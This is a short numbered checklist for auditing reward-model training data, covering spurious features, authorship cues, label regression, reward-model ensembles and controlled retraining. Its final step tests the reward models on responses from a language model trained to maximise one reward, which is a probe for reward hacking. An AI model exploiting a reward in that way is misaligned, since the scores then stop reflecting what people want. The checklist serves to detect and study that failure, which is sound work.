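1. List the features that the reward should depend on and those it should ignore. Before collecting labels, use a sparse autoencoder and a language model judge to find out which of them vary within pairs. Generate new responses for any important feature that doesn't.
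2. Count who wrote the chosen and rejected responses, and train a simple classifier to tell them apart. If it succeeds easily, find out which cues it uses.
3. Regress the labels on the features, allowing for length. Read the pairs behind any surprising result before deciding whether to relabel them, remove them or collect others.
4. Train several reward models on the same data. Use double rewrites to measure how each listed feature affects their scores.
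5. Retrain with different negatives and the same chosen responses, including a gibberish control. Measure the behaviour that matters, and compare any change with the variation between repeated runs.
6. Compare the reward models' scores on unfamiliar responses, including some from a language model trained to maximise one of the rewards. Have people judge the responses on which the scores disagree most, along with a random sample of the rest.
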